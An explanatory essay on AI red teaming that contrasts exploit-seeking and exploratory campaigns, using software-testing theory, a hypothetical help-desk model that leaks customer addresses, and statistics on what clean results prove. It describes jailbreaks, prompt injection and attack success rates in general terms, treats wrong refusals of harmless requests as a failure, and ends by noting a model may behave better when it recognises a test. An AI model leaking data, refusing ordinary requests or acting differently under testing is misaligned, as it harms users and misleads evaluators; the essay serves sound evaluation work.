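# Exploratory and exploit-seeking red teaming: what each reveals about AI models

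## What separates the two kinds of red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. For an AI model, this means trying to make it misbehave, for instance by insulting a customer or giving away private data. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this before they release a model, and outside researchers continue afterwards. The testers may be people, or other AI models that write the attacks automatically.

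Some red teams look for a working exploit, an input or procedure that reliably produces a forbidden result. Others try to learn under what conditions the model behaves well or badly. A developer learns different things from each, and it is not obvious which better predicts what will go wrong after public release.

Two common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model with an exploit that makes it give help its training or filters should have led it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user, who is usually the victim. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into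 an ordinary input field.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the home side and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems. AI developers took the term from computer security. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that the field still largely frames its work in the adversarial terms it inherited.

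The term "red teaming" reached a wider public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. Trying prompts on a chatbot is much more like stress testing than breaking into a network, a difference that CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, remarked on after the event.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six published exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what access testers need or what they should report. Some exercises targeted national security risks, while others began as open-ended experiments to see what a model could do. The paper argued that presenting such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater".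 Practitioners disagree too. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), people at contracting firms described red teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager likened it to content moderation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that automated methods have blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarking (running a fixed set of test questions).

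Feffer and colleagues partly answer this criticism themselves. They allow that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea", and in all six of their cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Majumdar and colleagues would broaden it further by having managers and lawyers question a project before anyone has built it. This breadth probably helps an organisation notice more kinds of trouble, but it does not help anyone interpret a test report, because "we red-teamed the model" does not specify what the testers were looking for. Feffer and colleagues begin their list of questions for planners with a similar concern, asking whether the exercise aims to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of one in particular.

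### An exploit or a map

Exploit-seeking red teaming aims to produce a working exploit and succeeds when it has one. Exploratory red teaming aims to map where, how and under what conditions a model's behaviour changes or fails. Computer security has long made a similar distinction. In an essay that dates from 2005, the security writer Daniel Miessler reserved "penetration test" for work towards a set goal, in which the tester is mostly unconcerned with other holes, and "vulnerability assessment" for work that compiles a complete list of vulnerabilities. The parallel is inexact because a map of a model's behaviour also includes where the model does well.

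The two kinds of red teaming have different goals, so they stop at different points. An exploit-seeking team can stop when it finds an attack that works reliably or when it runs out of money. An exploratory team records an early failure and keeps testing until it has reached enough of the conditions it set out to test, or until further tests no longer change its overall findings. The share of those conditions it has reached is called its coverage. The exploit-seeking team delivers a procedure that others can run and the developer can try to block, while the exploratory team delivers a table or description that links conditions to behaviour.

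The two kinds of red teaming also fail in different ways. An exploit-seeking campaign fails if it finds no exploit. That result may please the developer, but it can be hard to tell whether the model is robust or the testers weren't skilled enough. An exploratory campaign can find dozens of harmful responses and still fail if they all come from the same risk area. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues describes a similar problem in an early laboratory exercise, where some testers under time pressure kept returning to one risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. An exploratory campaign that finds few failures can still succeed if the testers tested a wide range of risks.

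Both kinds of team need a grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Automated campaigns usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula,

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|,

where D is the set of test queries and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with the adversarial query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. Everything hangs on I. Some researchers have a program search the response for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", and others have a language model read it and judge.

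What exploratory red teaming covers depends partly on the instructions given by whoever commissions it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing only the attacking model's instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named only the broad domain, but about 5 percent of the time when they were narrower. Across the whole experiment, changing the domain of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. The researchers conclude that coverage is largely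 "a design decision, not a discovery". They tested only three domains of harm and relied on one grader, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, when an exploratory report lists few failures in an area, that is partly evidence of what the testers set out to look for.

### One model, two campaigns

A hypothetical telephone company puts a language model on its help desk. The model can look up accounts but must never reveal one customer's data to anyone else.

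The exploit-seekers spend two days trying to make the model give out a stranger's address, and succeed on the 140th attempt. They repeat the approach in twenty fresh conversations and get an address in seventeen. They then send the company a write-up of the procedure and stop. The company learns that the leak is possible and that anyone who knows the approach will usually succeed. It still doesn't know whether the model leaks in other ways or how it treats honest customers, which nobody has examined.

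The explorers choose two languages, five topics, three tones and two conversation lengths. They hold twenty conversations for each of the sixty combinations, 1,200 in all. Their grader sorts the outcomes into correct answers, leaks, wrong refusals and invented answers. In a wrong refusal, which Lin and colleagues call "overkill", the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. An invented answer might be a refund rule that the company does not have. The results below are totals over topics and tones.

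| Conditions (300 conversations each) | Leaks | Wrong refusals | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| English, long | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Portuguese, short | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Portuguese, long | 25 | 3 | 48 |

Most of the leaks come from long conversations in Portuguese. In short English conversations the model never leaks, but it wrongly turns away 24 customers in 300. A developer might guess that the safety training contained few long Portuguese conversations, and that it made the model too cautious in short English ones. Either guess suggests what to test next. However, the explorers have no procedure for making the model leak on demand, since even in the worst row it leaks in only one conversation out of twelve.

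### Testing in proportion to use

The table contains 30 leaks in 1,200 conversations, or 2.5 percent. That figure does not predict how often the help desk will leak in service, because the explorers gave every combination the same number of conversations, whereas some combinations will come up more often than others with customers.

Operational testing is a third activity, which people often confuse with exploration. The tester draws inputs in the proportions expected in real use, called the operational profile, to estimate how often the model will fail. Suppose that 80 percent of the company's conversations are short and in English, 14 percent long and in English, 5 percent short and in Portuguese, and 1 percent long and in Portuguese. With those weights, the table implies a leak in about 0.26 percent of conversations, a tenth of the apparent rate. At a Brazilian subsidiary where every conversation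 is in Portuguese and half are long, it implies 4.5 percent. The model and the map are the same in both places, so the estimates differ only because the operational profiles do. Even these figures assume that customers' conversations are spread evenly over topics and tones, as the explorers' were.

So a map turns into an estimate only when somebody supplies the weights, and before release a developer mostly has to guess them. Operational testing, for its part, may barely sample the region where the model behaves worst. Of 1,200 conversations drawn from the first profile, only about twelve would come from that region, long conversations in Portuguese, and the tester would probably see at most one leak among them. The chip maker NVIDIA, which red-teams its own models, says explicitly that it does not use red teaming to measure rates. Its *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes the purpose as exploration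 and treats a single failure as enough to show that the failure is possible.

### Failures under attack and failures in ordinary use

The right weights depend on who is using the model. A thief who wants addresses and learns that long Portuguese conversations leak them will hold only those conversations, unlike a cross-section of customers. If one in twelve leaks an address, he has about an 82 percent chance of getting at least one in twenty tries. The average over all customers is irrelevant to him, but it is nearly all that matters to the company's complaints department.

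Real-world failures include those that somebody deliberately causes by attacking a model and those that arise in ordinary use. A testing method may predict the first kind well and the second badly. Exploit-seeking should be better at predicting failures under attack, because its testers work much as attackers do, and should help little in predicting ordinary failures such as a model inventing refund rules. This is an inference from the design of the tests, and evidence could overturn it.

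People who attack models for fun or for a living made a similar distinction. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. When the interviewees discussed harm, they often asked whether the user had meant to produce it. Someone who goads a chatbot for twenty turns to get an insult is unlikely to be hurt by it. By contrast, one interviewee had told a counselling model about some everyday problems, and the model suggested suicide.

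The distinction between the two kinds of red teaming is not always clear. A model that reveals private data after twenty turns is dangerous whether or not the user is an attacker, because nobody can predict when it will do so again. Prompt injection counts as an attack, even though the user is doing ordinary work.

### Explorers who find exploits

The interviews also show how easily one kind of red teaming turns into the other. When Inie and colleagues asked what the activity was called, six people said prompt engineering, four said red teaming, and at least 18 other terms, including "alchemy" and "scrying", came up only once or so. The researchers settled on red teaming and described it as "limit-seeking", because people who do it look for the limits of what a model will do. They noted that earlier definitions had required a target goal, but much of the activity they heard about had none.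 One interviewee spoke of losing an hour or two to "something I didn't even really mean to be trying out". Others played games with a fixed target, such as getting a model to give a recipe for an illegal drug. One man who wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters got a scene in which they hugged and discussed their feelings, which was a failure as an attack but a result that an explorer would have recorded.

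Inie and colleagues found these volunteers through online jailbreaking circles, at a time when professional teams for language models barely existed, and they caution that formal red teams may work differently. But a formal team could easily mix the two activities as well. One of the help-desk explorers might see a stranger's address halfway through a long conversation about a bill. She is still exploring if she records the leak and moves to the next combination, but if she spends the afternoon making the leak repeatable instead, she has switched to exploit-seeking and her coverage will suffer. Likewise, the exploit-seekers' 139 failed attempts roughly show what the model resists, if anyone kept notes. Most of the people in the interview study kept no structured record. Since either kind of campaign can produce the other's results, it makes sense to classify a campaign by its goal and stopping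 rule rather than by what it finds.

Security professionals tend to want more than an observed failure. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that imitating a realistic adversary is the defining feature of red teaming, and that AI testers should adopt the threat models and formal rules of engagement already used in computer security. Companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, apply a similar standard to individual findings. In its 2026 notice *Raising the bar*, the software-hosting company GitHub asks for a working proof of concept with demonstrated impact, and treats a report as incomplete if it says only that a flaw "could lead to" harm. It does so because it had seen a sharp rise in reports that proved unfounded when checked, and some other companies had closed their programmes altogether. OpenAI (2026), in the rules of its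 safety bounty, accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time.

A leak in one conversation out of twelve would not meet OpenAI's threshold. NVIDIA, by contrast, considers repeatability uninteresting at the discovery stage. Each position suits its purpose. Somebody has to read every bounty report and decide what to fix, and proof saves that person time. But if the invented help desk handles a million conversations under the first profile, 10,000 of them will be long and in Portuguese, and about 830 of those will leak.

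Requiring proof of an exploit doesn't settle what counts as one, so one company could reward a demonstration that another would reject. GitHub generally considers a prompt injection the user's own responsibility if it was in content the user chose to give an AI tool, but OpenAI will pay for an injection that reliably tricks a user's agent into leaking sensitive information.

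## What testing theory says about hunting for failures

Software engineers faced a similar choice long before chatbot red teaming. Most testers looked for failures where they expected them, such as at the extreme values of an input. A small minority ran the program on inputs typical of real use and waited for failures to occur. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) called the first approach "debug testing" and compared it mathematically with the second, operational testing.

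Earlier researchers had mostly compared testing methods by how likely each was to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compared them by how reliable the program would be once the testers had fixed every failure they found. The two measures can rank methods in opposite order, because some failures hardly ever occur in use and fixing them adds little reliability.

### Finding and fixing

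The analysis starts with the failure region, a set of failing inputs that one fix would correct. Frankl and colleagues preferred this term to "fault" because two programmers can repair the same failure in different ways and then disagree about what was wrong.

Each region has a failure rate q, the probability that a single input from ordinary use falls in it. It also has a detection rate d, the probability that a single debug test falls in it. An operational tester draws inputs as users do, so the chance of detection per test is q.

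Suppose there is only one region. A debug test misses it with probability 1 − d, so T independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. If they all miss, the released program still fails at rate q. If any test hits the region, the testers fix it and it no longer causes failures. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore q(1 − d)^T for debug testing and q(1 − q)^T for operational testing, so debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q.

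The comparison also depends on cost. If a fixed budget pays for fewer debug tests than operational ones, then for small rates debug testing does better only if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests. If one attempt by a specialist costs as much as a hundred automated conversations, it must be more than a hundred times as likely to hit the region as one conversation.

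Most programs have many failure regions. If they don't overlap, their contributions add up:

Debug testing: E = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

Operational testing: E = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

Here E is the expected remaining failure probability, and the sum runs over all regions. If d exceeds q in every region, debug testing must give the lower E. Frankl and colleagues call this condition a very strong assumption, and they suspect that testers' faith in debug testing usually rests on it.

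### The debugger's nightmare

They describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which debugging "goes on and on with apparent success" but achieves almost nothing. In their version, debug testers are equally likely to hit any of the regions. The invented numbers below are more extreme, with the most common failure also the hardest for debug testers to find, which could happen if that failure is scattered thinly over many kinds of input.

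Suppose a program has one large region with q = 0.01 and d = 0.001, and fifty small ones, each with q = 0.000001 and d = 0.01. Before testing, it fails on about one input in a hundred. A debug tester and an operational tester each run 500 tests.

Each small region has a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.007, of surviving the debug tests, and the large region has a probability of 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The debug tester can therefore expect to find and remove about 50 of the 51 regions, which leaves a failure probability of about 0.0061. The operational tester almost certainly finds the large region and misses any given small one. This tester finds only about one region but leaves a failure probability of about 0.00012, some fifty times lower. Counting the failures found would therefore favor the debug campaign, even though it leaves the higher failure probability.

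Real software contains many faults that rarely cause a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults observed each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

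Even testers with good instincts can miss the failures that matter most. Frankl and colleagues imagine a program with one failure region of rate 0.01 and five of rate 0.001, and a developer who wants to cut the total from 0.015 to 0.01. That requires fixing the large region or all five small ones. A debug tester runs six tests, one in each part of the input space that holds a region, with a 50 percent chance of hitting each small region and a 1 percent chance of hitting the large one. The tester has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one failure but only a 4.1 percent chance of reaching the target. Six operational tests have only an 8.7 percent chance of finding any failure but a higher chance, 5.8 percent, of reaching the target.

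### When attackers choose the inputs

Frankl and colleagues judge a failure only by how often ordinary use triggers it, not by how much harm it does, although they note that one could apply the same analysis separately to the most serious failures. They don't consider attackers, so the following extension of the worked example is an illustration and not one of their results.

Suppose that after release, attackers learn about the small regions and seek them out, raising each one's failure rate from 0.000001 to 0.001. The large region's rate stays at 0.01.

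| Testing before release | Regions found | Failure probability in ordinary use | Failure probability with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 500 debug tests | about 50 | 0.0061 | 0.0064 |
| 500 operational tests | about 1 | 0.00012 | 0.050 |

The order now reverses, with the program that had the operational tests failing about eight times as often as the other. A smaller rise would also have reversed it, because the two methods do equally well when the rate of each small region reaches about 0.00012.

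The debug tester's 0.0064 is an average over all inputs, and an attacker may need only one region. With these numbers, there is about a 28 percent chance that at least one of the fifty small regions remained after the debug tests. Zhao adds that attackers can adapt their inputs to a system's defences, so their chance of success need not follow any operational profile. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

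*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives a general explanation for the reversal. After T operational tests, a region with a high failure rate has probably been found and fixed, and one with a very low rate adds little to the program's expected failure rate. The worst case is a region with a rate of q = 1/(T + 1), but even that adds less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. N regions together therefore add less than N/(eT), whatever their individual rates. For 51 regions and 500 tests, that limit is about 0.038. The operational tester's 0.00012 is far below it, but the 0.050 after attackers arrive is above it, because the limit holds only while people use the program as the testers assumed.

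Bishop suggests making programs less sensitive to such changes by testing rarely used parts more than ordinary use would. He examined a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. When he assumed the program was tested on mid-range sensor values and then used at the extremes, the upper limit on its failure probability rose 346-fold. With tests spread evenly over the range, it rose by no more than 21 percent under the changes he tried. He would still keep realistic tests, partly because a perfectly balanced set of tests is rarely achievable.

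An exploratory red team that holds equally many conversations under every condition does something similar, so its work should stay useful longer than an operational tester's if the users change. This is only an analogy, because Bishop's argument is based on how often tests run each stretch of code, and a language model has nothing comparable to count.

### The number of tests and the rarest failures

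The better method can also change as testing goes on. Frankl and colleagues give a numerical example with 20 failure regions, each in its own part of the input space. The debug tester divides the tests equally among the parts. The largest region has a failure rate of 0.001, and 5 percent of the debug tests in its part hit it. The other nineteen each have a failure rate of 0.0001, but a debug test in the right part has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one.

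After 400 tests, the operational tester is slightly more likely to have found something (69 percent against 64), but the debug tester leaves a lower failure probability (0.00226 against 0.00250). The two failure probabilities are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000, operational testing has reduced the probability to 0.0007, while debug testing remains at 0.0019 because it has typically found none of the nineteen subtle regions. Frankl and colleagues admit that this case is contrived and that the early advantage is marginal. They conclude that a tester's choice of method should depend on how many tests they can run. But the tester can't know when to switch, because that depends on the regions nobody has found yet.

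They also ask how a debug tester with a fixed overall chance of hitting a failure should divide that chance among the regions. With one test, the tester should put all of it on the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, the tester should spread it more evenly, and in the limit every region should get the same share. For a red team, this suggests that breadth is worth more when the team can run many tests. A small team would do better to concentrate on the most common failure, if it can guess what that is.

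When a region's failure rate is one in a million, an operational tester would need about 690,000 tests for an even chance of hitting it. A debug tester with a detection rate of 0.01 would need 69. Frankl and colleagues conclude that when failures are this rare, only debug testing has some hope of improving the program further. It may still fail, because the testers may be looking in the wrong places. Even if it succeeds, it cannot show that the program has become so reliable. Operational testing could show this by putting a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, but it would require an infeasible number of tests.

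Some of the failures that worry AI developers most, such as a model giving detailed help with a weapon, may be very rare in ordinary conversation. Red teaming may be the only practical way to find them, but finding some would not show how many remain.

### Both kinds of red teaming as debug testing

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper about self-driving cars, says the key difference between debug and operational testing is whether the testers draw their inputs from the operational profile. By that criterion, exploit-seeking and exploratory red teaming are both debug testing unless the testers weight their inputs by use. Exploit-seekers concentrate their chance of detecting failures on a few regions of the input space, while explorers spread it over many.

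Suppose that, for the telephone company's help desk, each type of failure under each condition is one region. Long conversations in Portuguese make up 1 percent of use, and the model leaks an address in one out of twelve of them, so q is about 0.0008. The explorers devote a quarter of their conversations to that condition, so their d is about 0.021, some 25 times higher, and they are well placed to find the leak. But short English conversations make up 80 percent of use, and the model invents an answer in 2 percent of them. For that failure q is 0.016 and the explorers' d is only 0.005, so they would be less likely to find it than a tester who held ordinary conversations.

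Zhao notes that testers can get an unbiased estimate by weighting their results afterwards to match actual use, if they know how likely they were to choose each kind of input. But Zhao warns that "weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions". An exploit-seeking campaign leaves out most ordinary use, so weighting its results cannot give an estimate of everyday reliability. Weighting also doesn't change which failures the team found, so it doesn't improve the model.

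### How well language models fit the theory

Frankl and colleagues assume that the testers notice every failure, that each fix removes a whole region without causing new failures, that regions don't overlap, and that the same input always produces the same result. They acknowledge that these assumptions can fail for ordinary software, and none of them fits language models well.

Automated graders often misjudge whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight of them scored the same 1,040 responses, which came from an automated attack on two of Meta's Llama models. The attack success rates they reported ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. They disagreed about only 112 responses, but those included 39 of the 48 responses that human labellers had marked as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model graders against 6,442 responses that people had verified,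 and found that the graders substantially overstated attackers' success.

False alarms waste the developer's time, while missed failures lower the detection rate. One of the eight graders missed 21 of the 48 successes. If the grader in the operational testing example missed failures at that rate, the failure probability left after 500 tests would rise from 0.00012 to about 0.00065. That calculation assumes random misses. If a grader always misses the same kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

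Language models are also harder to fix cleanly than ordinary programs. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines, but a developer usually repairs a language model by training it further or adding a filter, and either may leave part of a failure region intact or create new failures such as wrong refusals. Frankl and colleagues warn that testers who know which part of the input space a failure came from may fix the program for only that part. A developer may make the same mistake with a red team's exploit by blocking its particular wording and little else. Imperfect fixes also weaken the case for debug testing in the worked example, because the debug tester makes about fifty changes to the program and the operational tester makes one.

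Overlap between regions mainly affects the count. A single fix may remove failures that look unrelated, so a red-team report that lists fifty jailbreaks could describe anywhere from one region to fifty. Adding up the contributions of overlapping regions overstates the total, which is why Bishop treats separate regions as the worst case.

The formulas still work when a model's output is random. If an input fails only some of the time, a tester can multiply its chance of being chosen by its chance of failing, as in the help-desk figures. But randomness makes it harder to confirm a fix, because an intermittent leak that hasn't been fixed can, by chance, not show up for many conversations in a row. Small changes in wording cause a similar problem. Zhao cites an experiment in which one language model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on the prompt's format, although the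 meaning stayed the same.

The formulas also treat each test as independent of the last, which probably understates what exploit-seekers can do. By the 140th attempt, the help desk's attackers had seen the previous 139 fail, so that attempt was presumably more likely to succeed than the first.

Operational testing depends on a realistic profile, and few outsiders have one for a language model. A company that already runs a chatbot can replay real conversations, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it used benchmark datasets as a stand-in and weighted them by size. In its evaluation, as Zhao reports, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another, and changing only the assumed mix of the two tests substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

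### Good averages and bad programs

The formulas give averages for one program whose failure regions are fixed. In practice, a company applies the same test routine to many programs without knowing which failures each contains. Pizza and Strigini (1998) studied how the results vary from one program to the next in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*.

In their main example, a program may contain up to ten large regions, each with a failure rate of 0.002 and a 10 percent chance of being present, and up to twenty small ones, each with a failure rate of 0.00002 and a 90 percent chance of being present. A debug test has the same small chance of hitting each region present. On the first test, the debug tester is slightly more likely to find a failure, but the operational tester's expected improvement is more than twelve times greater.

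After 16,384 tests, debug testing and operational testing leave the same average failure probability, about a ninth of what it was before testing. But around 10 percent of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region, and those programs fail about as often as an average untested one. A negligible share of operationally tested programs still contain a large region. After 32,768 tests, the average failure probability is more than six times lower with debug testing than with operational testing, but 1.2 percent of debug-tested programs still contain a large region.

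Pizza and Strigini then imagine an ideal debugger, who knows where every possible failure region would lie but not how large it is or how likely it is to be present. There are 52 possible regions, so 52 tests would remove every failure. If testing stops after 40, the ideal debugger and the operational tester have the same average result. However, 21 percent of the debugger's programs still contain a large region, compared with 3.5 percent of the operational tester's. Pizza and Strigini regard these results as conjectures drawn from a few examples. If the same pattern holds for language models, which their paper does not discuss, a developer who releases many versions and cannot tolerate one very bad release should consider more than a red team's average performance.

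The spread widens if failures cluster. In another version of the main example, one program in ten has all ten large regions and the rest have none. After 16,384 debug tests, 3 percent of programs still fail at a rate of 0.004 or more, compared with 0.5 percent when the regions occur independently. Language models could plausibly behave like the clustered version, since one bad batch of training data may cause many failures at once.

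### Switching methods partway

Operational testing makes most of its progress early. In Pizza and Strigini's main example, it typically finds all the large regions after one or two thousand tests, then improves the program very slowly. To overcome this limit, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, proposed using operational and debug testing together, and reported better reliability in a probabilistic analysis and simulations. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, in *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement*, choose tests using both the operational profile and a record of which parts of the code earlier tests have run.

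The worked example shows why a mixture can help. If a tester runs 250 operational tests and 250 debug tests, the expected failure probability is about 0.00064 in ordinary use and 0.0047 once the attackers arrive. The mixture does worse than operational testing alone in ordinary use, but better than debug testing alone in both situations, because the operational tests usually remove the large region and the debug tests remove most of the small ones.

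Other failure rates would favour a different split, and a tester doesn't know the rates in advance. A tester could compare the two methods directly by running full campaigns of both on the same software and measuring the reliability each achieves, but Frankl and colleagues considered this prohibitively expensive.

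## What a found exploit proves and what a clean result proves

The exploit-seekers' seventeen leaks in twenty conversations prove that the telephone company's model can give out a stranger's address, but not how often it will do so when deployed. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, describes this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" that does not attempt to measure anything.

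A clean result, meaning a campaign that found no failures, limits how common failures can be but doesn't prove they are impossible. If a model fails at rate p, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n passes can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 520 tests gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

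The help-desk explorers saw no leaks in 300 short English conversations, so the upper limit on the leak rate for such conversations is about 1 percent. If 800,000 of every million customer conversations are short and in English, the clean result is still compatible with nearly 8,000 leaks among them. The limit applies only if customers' conversations resemble the explorers'.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

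The upper limit doesn't tell a reader how much more confident to be after a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model fails at rate p, and under "acceptable risk" it fails at half that rate, because a 50 percent reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it under elevated risk divided by the probability of seeing it under acceptable risk:

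Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is near 1, the result should hardly change anyone's estimate of that risk.

A clean result is weaker evidence against elevated risk when the failure is rarer. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of elevated risk at about 44 percent. If the elevated rate is 1 percent, Λ is about 0.07 and the chance is about 7 percent.

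The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds by a factor F, roughly 2 ln(F) / p. Kaur sets F according to the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should ask for a hundredfold cut. That takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent.

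Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from a single failure in the same number of prompts, measuring both in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds.

| Elevated failure rate | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 3.78 bits for acceptable risk | 2.77 bits for acceptable risk |
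| 0.1% | 4,602 | 0.38 bits for acceptable risk | 0.63 bits for elevated risk |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 0.04 bits for acceptable risk | 0.96 bits for elevated risk |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 0.004 bits for acceptable risk | 1.00 bits for elevated risk |

With 520 prompts, the clean result and the single failure are equally strong evidence, half a bit each in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 0.13 percent. The clean result is the stronger evidence at higher rates and the weaker at lower ones. The rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007 percent.

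Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, and the defence is fair for common failures. But in the top row of the table, a clean result "outweighs" a failure only in the sense that it favours acceptable risk more strongly. An elevated rate of 1 percent would produce about five failures in 520 prompts on average, and the acceptable rate would produce between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either, so it also favours acceptable risk.

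All of this concerns rates. Kaur stresses that whether the model can produce a forbidden output at all is a separate question. One reproduced failure nearly settles it, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

Kaur applied the formulas to eight published test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1 percent failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every prompt. None is large enough for a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate, which would have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set. Kaur assumed these failure rates because developers have published few estimates.

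The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in families of ten and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Sampling several responses per prompt also complicates the failure rate. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, and the model misbehaved in about half of its responses to one of the four. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt from these figures, but not the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

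Most safety tests draw only one or a few responses for each prompt, so they can easily miss a prompt that produces harm one time in a thousand. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate such rates with far fewer samples than the thousands otherwise needed. The tester steers the model to produce harmful outputs more often, then weights each output to correct for the steering. This works only if the tester can calculate how likely the unsteered model was to produce each output.

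### Campaigns that break every model

A skilled attacker finds failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, so a clean result from that attacker should be stronger evidence that the model is safe. Kaur shows that this depends on how often the same attacker would succeed against a safe model.

Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely to survive as an unsafe one (90 percent against 10 percent), so one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence when the elevated failure rate is 0.1 percent.

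Now suppose the campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones. Safe models survive 15 percent of the time and unsafe ones 10 percent, a ratio of only 1.5. Five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the single failed campaign in the first case. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide none. Kaur's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for a published attack.

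The same reasoning applies to campaigns that succeed. In the first case, the red team is nine times as likely to break an unsafe model as a safe one, but in the second it is only 1.06 times as likely. A red team that breaks every model it tests still gives each developer something to fix. Its successes can't show which model is safer, though the time or money each one took might.

An attack success rate is therefore not enough to interpret a failed campaign. A tester can estimate how often the attack works on unsafe models by trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never report the result. Estimating how often the attack works on safe models is harder, because someone must first establish that a model is safe. A failed campaign would also be less reassuring than the reference model result suggests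 if the tested model behaves better when it recognises a test.

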